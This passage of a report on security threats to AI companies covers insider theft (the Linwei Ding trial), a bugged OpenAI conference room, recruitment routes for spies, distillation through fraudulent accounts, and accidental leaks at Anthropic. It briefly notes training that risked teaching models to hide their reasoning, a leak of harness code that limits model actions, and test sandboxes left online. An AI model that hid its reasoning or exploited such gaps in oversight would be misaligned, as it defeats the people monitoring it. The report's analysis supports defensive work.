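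Zhisuan proposed to build systems for training large AI models, and Ding's pitch openly relied on his employer's technology. A document he circulated in November 2023 referred to Google's platform of ten thousand processors and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could do this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

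Accounts of how Google found out differ in emphasis. McConnell (2026), in *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat*, writes that Google detected anomalous activity and referred it to law enforcement, whereas Bloomberg Government reports that the company locked Ding out after learning of a presentation he had given to investors in China. The 2024 indictment is consistent with both. In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded further files while he was in China. He told an investigator he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. That same month, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the earlier and much larger collection to his own computer. Google learned of the presentation only after he had resigned. It then cut off his access, searched his network activity history and found the year of uploads.

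Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and the FBI searched his home the day before. Google had records of his uploads all along but had no reason to review them until he attracted attention by other means. Google's monitoring did catch a late upload, but the main theft was over before anyone questioned him.

### Why the numbers differ

Reports of the case give at least five figures for what Ding took. Most of the confusion comes from counting different things.

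| Figure | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 files | First indictment, March 2024 | Confidential files that investigators had identified by then |
| More than 1,000 files | Second indictment, February 2025 | Unique confidential files in the personal account |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | The government's total, in reports of the 2026 proceedings | Everything he transferred |
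| More than 2,000 pages | Evidence at trial | Pages containing Google's AI trade secrets |
| 105 documents | Prosecutors' case at trial | Documents that the government called trade secrets |

The file count rose between the indictments as the case grew from four categories of secret to seven. The page count appears to fall because prosecutors had to prove to a jury that each item met the legal definition of a trade secret, so they chose a smaller set that they could prove, about one document in twelve. The rest may have been confidential, and Google's rules may have forbidden Ding to copy them, but breaking a company rule isn't a federal crime. Mint's report of the sentencing still gives 500 files and attributes the figure to the trial, so the older number will probably keep circulating alongside the newer ones.

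### The trial

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan To Steal* announced a second indictment, which charged each of the seven categories twice, once as theft and once as economic espionage. Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage counts because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated what he did. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, holding that the statute requires no such involvement despite the word "espionage" in its title, Courthouse News reported. A person can commit the offence alone and without the foreign government's knowledge, provided that he intends or knows that the government will benefit.

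At a hearing in April 2025, the judge said he couldn't "shake the feeling" that the government wouldn't have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyer Lora Krsulich conceded that he might have been a bad employee but told the jury that this is not a crime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The defence argued that the documents weren't trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. More than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them, and the company labelled its confidential material inconsistently. The defence also stressed that Ding had never used the documents, sold them or passed them on.

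The jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts. The verdict implies that security measures can be reasonable in law and still fall far short of what a security engineer would want. Access for 160,000 people is hard to reconcile with least privilege. It also gave the defence its best argument. A company with tighter document permissions would have had a smaller leak and an easier time in court.

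### The judge's objection

Ding's lawyers asked for an acquittal or a new trial. To overturn a guilty verdict for lack of evidence, a judge must read the evidence in the prosecution's favour and still find that no rational jury could have convicted. In late June, Judge Chhabria let the theft convictions stand and put off ruling on the espionage counts, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts.

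His first reason concerned timing. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding committed the theft between May 2022 and April 2023. Their best evidence of a link to the Chinese state came from the following autumn, when Ding applied to a government-backed "talent plan" in Shanghai and discussed work with two government-controlled organisations. His application said he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. But a criminal must have the required intent when he commits the crime. If Ding first thought of the Chinese government as a customer in September, an upload he made in April was not economic espionage.

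Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports two answers from prosecutors. They argued that Ding had planned from the start to make his company succeed by working with the state, so a jury could infer the intent as early as May 2022. They also argued that the theft hadn't ended in April, and that Ding was using "different means of committing the same crime" when he downloaded the same secrets in December, after the talent-plan application. The judge replied that they had never presented the December download to the jury as theft. Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo said a few sentences at trial would have fixed the problem.

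The second reason concerned Ding's intent. Chhabria wrote that nobody had shown that any of Ding's Chinese colleagues had government ties, or that Ding had meant to hand secrets to an official. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that Chhabria conceded at most that Ding had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023.

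The timing argument is the stronger of the two. Someone who sells a supercomputer to a state agency wants to be paid, but he also knows the agency will benefit, and that knowledge satisfies the statute. If prosecutors had built their case around the December download, the distinction between profiting from a government and benefiting it might not have saved Ding. Other cases have had better evidence of the connection than Ding's application form. McConnell compares him with Xiaorong You, a chemist who took formulas for can coatings worth roughly $120 million and planned a rival venture in China with substantial funding from the Chinese government.

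### Sentence, appeals and sanctions

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint and NDTV Profit report the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports it as $2,500.

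The theft counts alone carried a theoretical maximum of seventy years. The federal sentencing guideline range, which depends heavily on financial loss in such cases, was zero to six months. The judge thought this too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort" to steal. Twelve days earlier, in the acquittal order, he had described the same theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Both descriptions may be fair, since Ding copied documents patiently for a year and then did very little with them. That his sentence is one day short of a year may also matter to Ding. He is a lawful permanent resident who faces possible removal from the United States, and a full-year sentence can make the immigration consequences worse.

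Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. The standard for the government's appeal may be less demanding than The Next Web suggests, because the appeal court will examine the evidence afresh and must read it in the prosecution's favour. If the government wins, the court can restore the jury's verdict without a second trial, and Ding would face a new sentence.

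On 19 October the State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports the department's claim that MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan and says the sanctions came without warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

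The sanctions rest on the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which covers foreign companies that knowingly engage in or benefit from significant theft of trade secrets on or after 5 January 2023. The last four months of Ding's uploads fall within that period, as does the December download. Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) reproduces the listing of one MiraclePlus fund, which blocks the fund's property in the United States, bars Americans from almost all dealings with it and limits what US banks may lend it. The Act doesn't require the government to prove its case to a jury first or to show that a foreign government gained. The US government was therefore able to treat the matter as a threat to the nation two months after a judge had found no proof of a benefit to the Chinese state.

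The Chinese government said its progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets and promised to respond with unspecified measures. A week later, its commerce ministry published draft rules that would let it restrict investment, trade and entry by foreign companies it finds have infringed Chinese trade secrets. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) interprets the draft partly as a sign that China now has more secrets of its own to protect.

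### When the engineer joins a competitor

Ding wanted to start a company, but engineers who take trade secrets more often join an existing rival. The former employer then usually sues without waiting for a prosecutor. It can sue the engineer for what he took, but to recover from the new employer it has to show that the new employer acquired, disclosed or used the secrets and knew or should have known where they came from.

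xAI ran into that difficulty when it sued OpenAI in September 2025. It accused OpenAI of hiring away its staff in order to obtain its source code and its methods for building data centres. It named several former employees, including the engineer Xuechen Li, whom it had already sued separately for allegedly copying confidential files before he left. OpenAI answered that it had no interest in other laboratories' secrets and that the suit belonged to a campaign of harassment by Elon Musk, xAI's founder, who had helped to found OpenAI and was already suing it over other matters.

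In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's complaint but allowed it to file a new one. She found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI told departing employees to take files or used any files they took. She did not decide whether any individual had stolen anything. The ruling makes sense as policy, because otherwise every company that hired from a rival would be responsible for whatever a new recruit had on an old laptop. But it also makes it hard for the former employer to make its case, because any evidence that the files were used would be on the rival's servers.

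A plaintiff with better evidence can still lose over whether its information legally counts as a secret. Three engineers left Comet Technologies, which makes radio-frequency equipment, for its competitor XP Power, allegedly with thousands of confidential documents. According to National Law Review's *A $40 Million Jury Instruction Error Sends Trade Secret Dispute Back* (2026), a jury awarded Comet $20 million in compensation and another $20 million as punishment. In July 2026 a federal appeals court reversed the award because the trial judge had told the jury that XP had to prove the information was readily ascertainable by lawful means, when federal law required Comet to prove that it was not.

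The same rule will apply when AI companies sue in the federal courts of the western states. It may hurt them more than it hurt Comet, because researchers at different laboratories often work on similar ideas at the same time and publish many of them. A company that accuses a competitor of stealing a training method must be prepared to show that the competitor's own staff couldn't readily have worked it out from the literature.

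### Whether punishment deters

Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026) reports that after the verdict Google and the US Attorney in San Francisco both said the jury had sent a clear message to anyone tempted to steal trade secrets. Chhabria gave deterrence as one of his reasons for sending Ding to prison. The argument has some force with this group, because engineers at leading AI companies earn a great deal and have good prospects, so even a short sentence harms them far beyond the months in prison. Ding's lawyers stressed this harm, writing that he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company and that his start-up was defunct. They concluded that the publicity was deterrent enough and asked for three months of home confinement.

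Longer sentences than Ding's are possible without an espionage conviction. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who pleaded guilty to a single count of theft after transferring more than 3,600 files from a company in the Los Angeles area, received 46 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. His files included technology for detecting missile launches, so the cases are hard to compare, but someone considering a theft might reasonably conclude from Ding's sentence that courts punish the theft of AI secrets less severely.

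The main argument against relying on punishment concerns the odds of getting caught. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found much stronger evidence that people are deterred by the certainty of being caught than by longer sentences. If an engineer puts his chance of being caught at one in ten, Ding's sentence amounts to an expected five weeks in prison, and Gong's to about twenty. Both seem small compared with the value of a successful AI start-up. Ding went on copying for almost a year without being stopped, and he might never have been caught if he had not presented his company in public. Companies can do more than courts to raise the chance that such copying is detected.

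Threats also work poorly on people whom American courts can't reach. Ding was a day from leaving the country when the FBI searched his home. Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial* reports that in July 2026 the Justice Department abandoned a fifteen-year-old espionage case against a group of Chinese steel companies a few days into the trial. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* presents sanctions as a response to this gap, because they can hurt a beneficiary abroad that will never appear in court. Sanctions might make Chinese investors ask harder questions of a founder who boasts about his last employer's technology. They could also teach such founders not to boast, which would remove the kind of clue that led Google to search its records in Ding's case.

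## How spies reach an AI company

Linwei Ding seems to have copied Google's files on his own initiative. Organised espionage usually starts with a rival or a government deciding what it wants and looking for a person who can get it. AI companies warn their staff about several ways of doing this, but courts have confirmed few of them at such companies.

| Route | Best documented AI example | Standing |
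|---|---|---|
| Approaching and recruiting staff | A stranger who befriends an OpenAI parent at a playground | Warning in staff training; a jury found that it happened at Twitter |
| Pressure on relatives | No public case | Warning only |
| Placing a candidate under their own name | No public case | Warning only; a whistleblower alleged it at Twitter |
| Hiring under a false identity | North Korean workers, including one at a maker of AI defence equipment | Fraud proven by a guilty plea |
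| Eavesdropping | The recorder at OpenAI | Alleged; trial due in January 2027 |
| Hiring staff away | Anthony Levandowski's move from Google's self-driving cars to Uber | Theft of one document proven by a guilty plea |

### Approaches and pressure

OpenAI's security training includes a story about a spy at a playground, Mint reports, citing people familiar with the training. In the story, a friendly stranger with a child keeps turning up, asks an employee about work, and turns out to be a spy. It is unclear whether this happened or OpenAI made it up as a lesson. The company also warns staff about people who offer money, listen in cafés or pretend romantic interest. Employees at Anthropic and Google have heard similar warnings.

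Such warnings show what security teams fear, which may differ from what spies most often do. Randy Watt, whose firm sells threat assessments, told the same reporters that catching one person means "there are half a dozen out there". He gave no basis for the number, and undetected spies cannot be counted.

In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, who had managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about critics of the kingdom for hundreds of thousands of dollars. He received 42 months in prison. Abouammo wasn't an engineer, but he could open the records that the people paying him wanted. At an AI company, a customer support worker who can read users' conversations might be just as useful to a foreign government, and would probably earn far less than a researcher.

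Spies can recruit employees through coercion as well as money. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle*, published in 2024, warned of employees whose authoritarian home countries press them into spying. A government can threaten a parent or sibling who still lives there. This kind of recruit may be hard to notice, because someone who acts out of fear for a relative need not have the grievance or money trouble that counts as a warning sign in the critical-path model. The employee may also be afraid to tell the company, especially if they would lose their job for doing so.

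China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, and almost all of these people will never spy for anyone. Some officials in the Trump administration nevertheless consider employing Chinese nationals a security weakness in itself. A company that refused to hire them would lose a large part of its potential research staff, and many would presumably go to work for its competitors. The refusal also would not have excluded Abouammo, who was an American citizen.

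### Candidates with something to hide

A foreign intelligence service can also have an agent apply for a job at the company. In the simplest version, the agent applies under their real name, has the qualifications they claim, and does the work well. RAND lists this route among its attack vectors, but no leading AI developer has publicly identified such a person. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, made the best-known allegation of this kind in 2022, when he told US authorities that the Indian government had forced Twitter to hire one of its agents. Twitter called his wider complaint inaccurate. Placement is hard to prove because an agent sent to take a job has much the same employment record as an employee who joined honestly and was recruited as a spy later.

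False identities are easier to prove, because the name belongs to someone else. In 2024 KnowBe4, an American security-training company, hired a software engineer for its internal AI team. The man, who KnowBe4 said was North Korean, had passed four video interviews and a background check using a stolen American identity and an AI-altered photograph. The company's security software detected malware when it began loading on his new work laptop, and KnowBe4 said he had accessed none of its data.

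In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Koreans get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies. The scheme brought in over $17 million. Most of these workers seem to want wages, which their government needs because of sanctions, so their employers are victims of fraud more often than of espionage. But the workers still get an employee's access, and some use it to open sensitive files. According to the US Justice Department, in early 2024 a worker in a similar scheme opened files, including export-controlled technical data, at a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. Kejia Wang, an American who helped run that scheme, pleaded guilty. His plea is good evidence of the fraud, but not of what anyone later did with the files.

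The contractor didn't develop large language models, and a laboratory that expects its researchers in the office is harder to fool this way. But the laboratory's suppliers, such as data-labelling firms and cloud consultants, may be less strict. They can hire remotely, and the laboratory may never meet the person who gets access.

### Hiring staff away

A rival can often get what it wants by offering a better salary. Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving cars, downloaded thousands of files before he left in January 2016. Uber bought his new company later that year. Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber and settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million, so no court decided whether Uber had used Waymo's trade secrets. In 2020 Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing one document and received 18 months in prison, but Donald Trump pardoned him before he served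 any of it.

Apple made a broader accusation in July 2026, when it sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees over plans for consumer devices. By then, more than 400 people had moved from Apple to OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Apple alleges that OpenAI encouraged candidates who still worked at Apple to study confidential material before their interviews and to bring components and prototypes to "show-and-tell" sessions. OpenAI replied that it had no interest in other companies' trade secrets, and in August it asked the court to dismiss the case (Axios, *OpenAI moves to dismiss Apple's trade secret lawsuit*, 2026). OpenAI also published emails and messages in its defence, but they supported only part of its rebuttal, according to Ticong's *OpenAI Releases Records Disputing Apple's Trade-Secret Account* (2026), which notes that no court had determined whether anyone took or used a secret.

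The number of people who moved proves very little, since better pay and an interesting product would explain it. What the interviewers asked for matters more. An engineer can explain how she approaches a difficult design without revealing her employer's designs, but bringing in a prototype would reveal one. If Apple can prove that OpenAI requested prototypes, it will have linked the new employer to the secrets, which xAI could not do when it sued OpenAI.

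*The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, asks how xAI could ever have proved that OpenAI used what its recruits allegedly took. Use of a stolen training method is harder to prove than use of a stolen physical component, because an expert can examine a component found in a competitor's product, but a training method may leave no recognisable trace in the finished model.

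### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at the company as an engineer since July 2025. OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case has not gone to trial.

Prosecutors say Alfozan installed the recorder on or about 28 September. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he had no authority to enter the room or join its meetings, which often dealt with unpublished research, product plans and relations with governments. About six weeks earlier, he had used one of OpenAI's internal AI tools to look up meeting rooms and had asked where external partners usually met, according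 to court documents described in Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026).

Anyone arranging a meeting might ask the same things, so it would be unreasonable to expect the questions to raise an alarm. But the tool did make his task slightly easier, because without it he would have had to ask a colleague, who might have wondered why a product engineer wanted to know. It also kept a record, which is now part of the case against him.

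OpenAI had no camera in the room when the recorder was planted. Cameras elsewhere recorded Alfozan nearby on ten days in September. By 5 October there was a camera in the room, and prosecutors say it filmed him checking the place where the recorder had been. That day security staff found a second recording device in a bag with his wallet and identity card. A caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* says the footage from 5 October shows him planting the recorder, but staff had found it five days earlier. If the man on film is Alfozan, the limits on who could use the room evidently didn't keep him out.

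#### What the recordings show

The recorder has so far produced no evidence of what anyone said. OpenAI copied its memory card but could not recover or decrypt any of the files, according to the FBI agent's affidavit. The recordings that prosecutors rely on come from Alfozan's computer. Prosecutors told the court they had found 540 recordings, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Most of the 540 may therefore have nothing to do with the company.

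Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* summarises an earlier filing, which dates the OpenAI recordings to various points throughout September. The device that staff discovered had apparently been in place for only two days, so it can't have made most of them. Prosecutors also say the employee uploaded some recordings to the storage service Dropbox, made transcripts with AI and sorted them by date, and that his phone held pictures of a "strategic partnership" document marked confidential.

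Federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in, so it matters whether Alfozan was in these meetings. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) quotes prosecutors as saying he recorded many that "he had no authority to, and did not, attend". If they can prove that, they don't need to show that he gave the recordings to anyone or that the conversations contained trade secrets. The charge also covers an attempt, so the unreadable memory card weakens their case less than it may seem to.

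On 14 October OpenAI said it had "no indications" at that time that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026). This is reassuring about the company's files, but it does not cover what executives discussed in the room, which is what a hidden recorder would capture.

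OpenAI also credited its AI models with helping to trace the device to Alfozan. Adam Pilton, a security adviser interviewed for Cybernews' *OpenAI's spy device investigation faces expert skepticism*, thinks that people did the main work and that the company saw a chance to advertise. He had no inside knowledge of the investigation, but the published evidence somewhat supports his view, since much of it is camera footage and the contents of a bag.

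#### The Saudi contacts

Prosecutors say Alfozan exchanged frequent messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to come home and work on a planned AI project. In May 2026 this person wrote "Saudi needs you more then the US!" and Alfozan answered "100", according to the filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). Prosecutors took the answer as agreement. They also cite contacts with the Saudi communications ministry and the Saudi consulate's offer to help fund his bail.

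His travel plans looked suspicious too. He had booked one-way flights to Saudi Arabia for himself, his wife and their baby for 12 October. After the arrest, a member of the Saudi military booked other flights for the wife and child, who left without him. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), the defence says that this person is a relative by marriage, and that the wife left because of a visa problem and plans to return.

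All of this is consistent with a spy preparing to leave, but also with an engineer who had accepted a job in his own country. The messages made public so far concern employment. Prosecutors have not announced any request for information about OpenAI or any recording sent to someone in Saudi Arabia, either of which would be much stronger evidence of spying.

The Times of Israel reports that in mid-November they conceded they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. A week later the prosecutor Nick Parker told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on the defendant's computer. Both statements can be true, because a person can possess a trade secret without having stolen it with the intent that the theft statutes require. They are harder to reconcile with the announcement of his arrest, in which the director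 of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, spoke of protecting American intellectual property "from foreign threats".

Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. An earlier lawyer called the accusations wholly out of character, and his current lawyer, David Rizk, expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory". The defence has not publicly explained what the recordings were for.

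#### Bail and trial

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held on 19 October because he saw a "significant" risk that Alfozan would fail to appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Tse changed his mind on 24 November, finding that a case limited to intercepting conversations didn't justify keeping Alfozan in jail. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said. The remark concerned the charge in front of him and doesn't clear Alfozan of espionage, which prosecutors could still charge if they found the evidence.

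Alfozan's bond is $1 million. He must pay half himself, and three old friends guarantee the rest. He must wear a GPS ankle monitor, obey a curfew and stay in northern California. Infobae's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026) adds that he may not contact OpenAI's employees or see company information beyond what his defence requires.

Prosecutors had objected that the request for Alfozan's release wrongly treated their investigation as complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The day after the judge allowed the release, they asked the court to send him back to jail, and it scheduled a hearing for 3 December. Rizk, Alfozan's lawyer, says his client is complying with every condition. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for more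 time. Alfozan faces up to five years in prison, a third of the maximum term for economic espionage, and a $250,000 fine.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor may not need an insider. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. To improve its model at repairing software, for instance, a company could submit 100,000 faulty programs, keep the repairs that work and train on those. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing it to a rival's model requires only customer access, and the rival's weights and source code never leave its servers. The result is a partial copy, which imitates the answers it was trained on and may do badly on kinds of work the questions didn't cover.

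In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning and grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, using software tools and analysing data |
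| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and coordinating software tools |

OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a US House committee. Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to draw out Gemini's reasoning, but didn't name a company. Anthropic said it had identified the three developers from internet addresses, account details and information from other companies. Outsiders can't check this, because the records belong to Anthropic.

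The totals are also easy to misread. DeepSeek reported in its 2025 paper on R1 that about 800,000 selected examples were enough to pass much of the model's reasoning ability to smaller models. MiniMax's alleged total is sixteen times that number, and DeepSeek's is less than a fifth of it. A few hundred thousand well-chosen exchanges could still be valuable, but some of them could also come from testing a competitor's product, which every developer does.

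The three companies did not immediately answer reporters' requests for comment. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier version of the charge in 2025, writing in *Nature* that it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's answers, although the web pages it collected contained some. After the White House accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in April 2026, China's foreign ministry called the claim groundless.

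Whether distillation is theft depends partly on what the copier takes. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* sets out an argument that it differs from ordinary reverse engineering. Someone who dismantles a product has bought it, but a closed model's customer has bought only controlled access, because the developer deliberately withholds the model itself. On this view, a distiller extracts the learned abilities that the developer chose not to release.

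The opposing argument is that the developer sells answers, so a customer who reads a million of them and works out what the product does has only reverse-engineered it. Developers are also poorly placed to call learning from someone else's text theft, since they trained their models on enormous amounts of writing without asking its authors. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

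The fraudulent accounts give developers a better case, because the federal statute that permits reverse engineering also lists misrepresentation among the improper ways to acquire a secret. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a program to harvest millions of insurance quotes could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote for free. A court might treat harvesting millions of answers through false accounts similarly, but it would first have to decide that the answers reveal a secret. A developer suing for breach of its terms of service would not have to prove that they do.

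Winning either claim against a company in China would be slow, and collecting damages might be impossible. Developers mostly try to detect and close such accounts instead. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 of them at once.

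## Human error and designs that allow for it

An AI company can also expose its secrets through human error. In the last week of March 2026, Anthropic twice published internal material by accident, first thousands of unpublished files and then the source code of Claude Code, its AI coding tool. That summer, several developers learned that cybersecurity tests they had thought were isolated had an open internet connection. As far as anyone knows, nobody who set up these systems meant any harm, so defences designed to detect malicious intent would have missed these mistakes.

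### Kinds of error

Most accounts of human error borrow their terms from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents in fields such as aviation and medicine. He sorted errors by where an action goes wrong. In a slip, someone has a sound plan but carries it out wrongly, often because their attention wanders. In a lapse, they forget a step. In a mistake, they carry out the plan as intended, but the plan was wrong, usually because it rested on a false belief. Reason kept deliberate rule-breaking separate from errors and called it a violation. People who commit violations rarely want to cause harm. They break the rule to save time or because they think it is silly.

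| Kind | AI example | What tends to help |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | In January 2024 Anthropic said a contractor had inadvertently sent a file with some customers' names and credit balances to an outside party | Software that questions an unusual recipient |
| Lapse | Anthropic staff apparently forgot to mark unpublished files as private | A default that is safe when people forget |
| Mistake | A testing firm gave its fictional target a name that belonged to a real website | Checking the belief before relying on it |
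| Violation without ill intent | An xAI employee changed Grok's prompt without asking, thinking it would help | A barrier, and a quick way to get permission |

These labels involve some guesswork, because the kind of error depends on what the person was thinking. If the contractor mistyped an address, that was a slip, but if he thought the recipient was entitled to the file, it was a mistake. Training can correct that kind of false belief, but it does little about slips and lapses, since the person already knew what to do.

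In *Human error*, a paper for doctors, Reason (2000) described two ways of responding to an accident. An employer who takes the person approach blames whoever acted last for being forgetful or careless. One who takes the system approach looks at the conditions people work in and builds defences that stop errors or limit the damage. Reason also distinguished active failures, the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with a system, from latent conditions, the weaknesses that designers and managers left in it earlier. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues set out the four levels of Reason's theory: the unsafe act, its preconditions, its supervision and the influence of the whole organisation.

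Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that involved both active failures and underlying conditions. In spring 2026 the company found that some of its training runs had accidentally trained models on their own written-out reasoning. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it might teach a model to hide its real reasoning. The active failures were several wrong settings. While tracing them, engineers found further problems caused by untidy code, and the company was by then producing new training tasks faster than it could vet them. Correcting only the settings would have left both of these underlying conditions in place.

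James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, so that an accident happens only when the holes line up. If three independent checks each miss one error in ten, only one error in a thousand gets past all of them. But checks are often less independent than they look. If all three rely on the same false belief, they all miss the same errors, and a fourth check that relies on that belief adds nothing.

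### The unpublished files

Anthropic ran its blog on an outside content management system, which is software for storing and publishing web pages. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported on 26 March that every file staff uploaded was public unless someone set it to private. Apparently nobody did this for some files that should have been private. Anyone who knew how to ask the system for unpublished files could get them without logging in, even though the website didn't link to them. Alexandre Pauwels, a Cambridge security researcher who examined the material for Fortune, found close to 3,000 files that had never appeared on the company's news or research pages.

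Many of the files were old logos and banners. But the store also held a draft announcement of a model that Anthropic called its most capable yet, details of a private retreat for European chief executives, and an image whose title referred to an employee's parental leave. Anthropic said the drafts were unrelated to its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture.

A script could have caught this from the outside by listing every file in the store that it could open without logging in and comparing the result with the list of published pages. Its first run would have found a great many files that were not on the list. Asking staff to take care over each upload is much less reliable. If they forget the setting once in a hundred times, 3,000 confidential uploads leave about 30 files open.

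Anthropic closed the store after Fortune told it about the problem, but Fortune already had the draft announcement and reported on it. Only access logs, if anyone kept them, could show who else had copied the files.

### The Claude Code release

Claude Code runs on customers' computers, so Anthropic distributes it through npm, a public registry where developers download software. Before a release, a tool compresses the code so that it runs quickly, which also makes it very hard for people to read. At the end of March, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 with a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code back to the original.

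Accounts differ on how the map exposed the code. Ng (2026) writes in *How Basic Oversights Exposed Anthropic’s Secrets* that it let anyone reverse the compression, and that Anthropic's build tool produces such maps unless an engineer switches them off. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, the map pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held the full source. If Axios is right, at least two things went wrong, because the map could have exposed the code only if outsiders could also open the archive.

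The leak gave outsiders nearly 2,000 files and more than 500,000 lines of code for the harness, the software around a model that directs its use of other programs and limits what it does. Competitors could also learn about features that Anthropic had built but not released and, Axios reported, see internal data on model performance. Information Age noted that the leak did not include the model or its weights, and Anthropic said it contained no sensitive customer data or credentials.

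A program that compared the finished package's contents with an approved list could have stopped the release, however the map got there. In *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026), Roy Paz of the security company LayerX suggests that someone took a shortcut past the normal safeguards. Anthropic denied this. If the denial is accurate, staff didn't bypass the safeguards, but the safeguards let through a package that gave away the source code. An early version of Claude Code had leaked in a similar way in February 2025, so the company had thirteen months to add a check for this fault.

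Developers put the code on GitHub within hours, and Anthropic responded with copyright takedown notices that affected more than 8,000 repositories, by Ng's count. As with Meta's LLaMA weights, the notices couldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded.

### "Human error, not a security breach"

Anthropic told reporters that the Claude Code leak was "human error, not a security breach". The phrase implies that a breach requires an intruder, so an error cannot also be a breach. The distinction is useful because an intruder may still have access, or may have taken more than the company knows, so customers who hear of a breach have reason to change their passwords. After an accidental release, the company can at least check what it published.

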